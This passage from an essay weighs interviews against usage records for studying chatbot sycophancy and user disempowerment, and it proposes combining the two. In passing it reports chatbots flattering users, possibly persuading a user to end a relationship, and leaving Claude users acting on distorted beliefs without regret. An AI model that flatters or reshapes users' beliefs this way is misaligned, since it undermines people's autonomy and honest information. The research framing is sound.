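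Users sometimes resist flattery outside the logged conversation, so the log might show only a user accepting praise. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people described checking ChatGPT's answers against books, search engines and other chatbots. One pretended to be somebody else to see whether the answer would change.

### What interviews and records each miss

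Interviews take place when people are calm and have an attentive listener, so the interviews can miss what those people do when tired or upset. Interviews also miss values that a person has never put into words, and the questions can suggest an answer. Someone who approves of a well-written values card may be recognising her own value or adopting one that GPT-4 has just suggested.

Usage records show what people did, but not whether they endorse it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a message ending her relationship and sends it unchanged. She may have decided months ago and only needed help with the wording, or the chatbot may have persuaded her to end it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to a chatbot isn't disempowering in itself, but a classifier can't distinguish these cases without information about what she wanted beforehand.

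The same problem affects people who deliberately limit themselves. A woman who has asked an assistant to enforce her spending limit, and who asks its permission before every large purchase, may be following a careful plan, but she might look as though she has handed over control of her life. By contrast, if a man spends every evening discussing fonts for a novel he never writes, the screening would probably classify his conversations as harmless technical use.

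Researchers could use both methods with the same volunteers. They would first ask people what they wanted from a chatbot and what kinds of help they would regret, then follow their conversations with permission, and ask about particular exchanges weeks later. The woman who ended her relationship could then say whether she considered the message her own. The later interview would be less reliable for people whose beliefs the chatbot had changed, because most of the Claude users who acted on a distorted belief expressed no regret and went on believing it.
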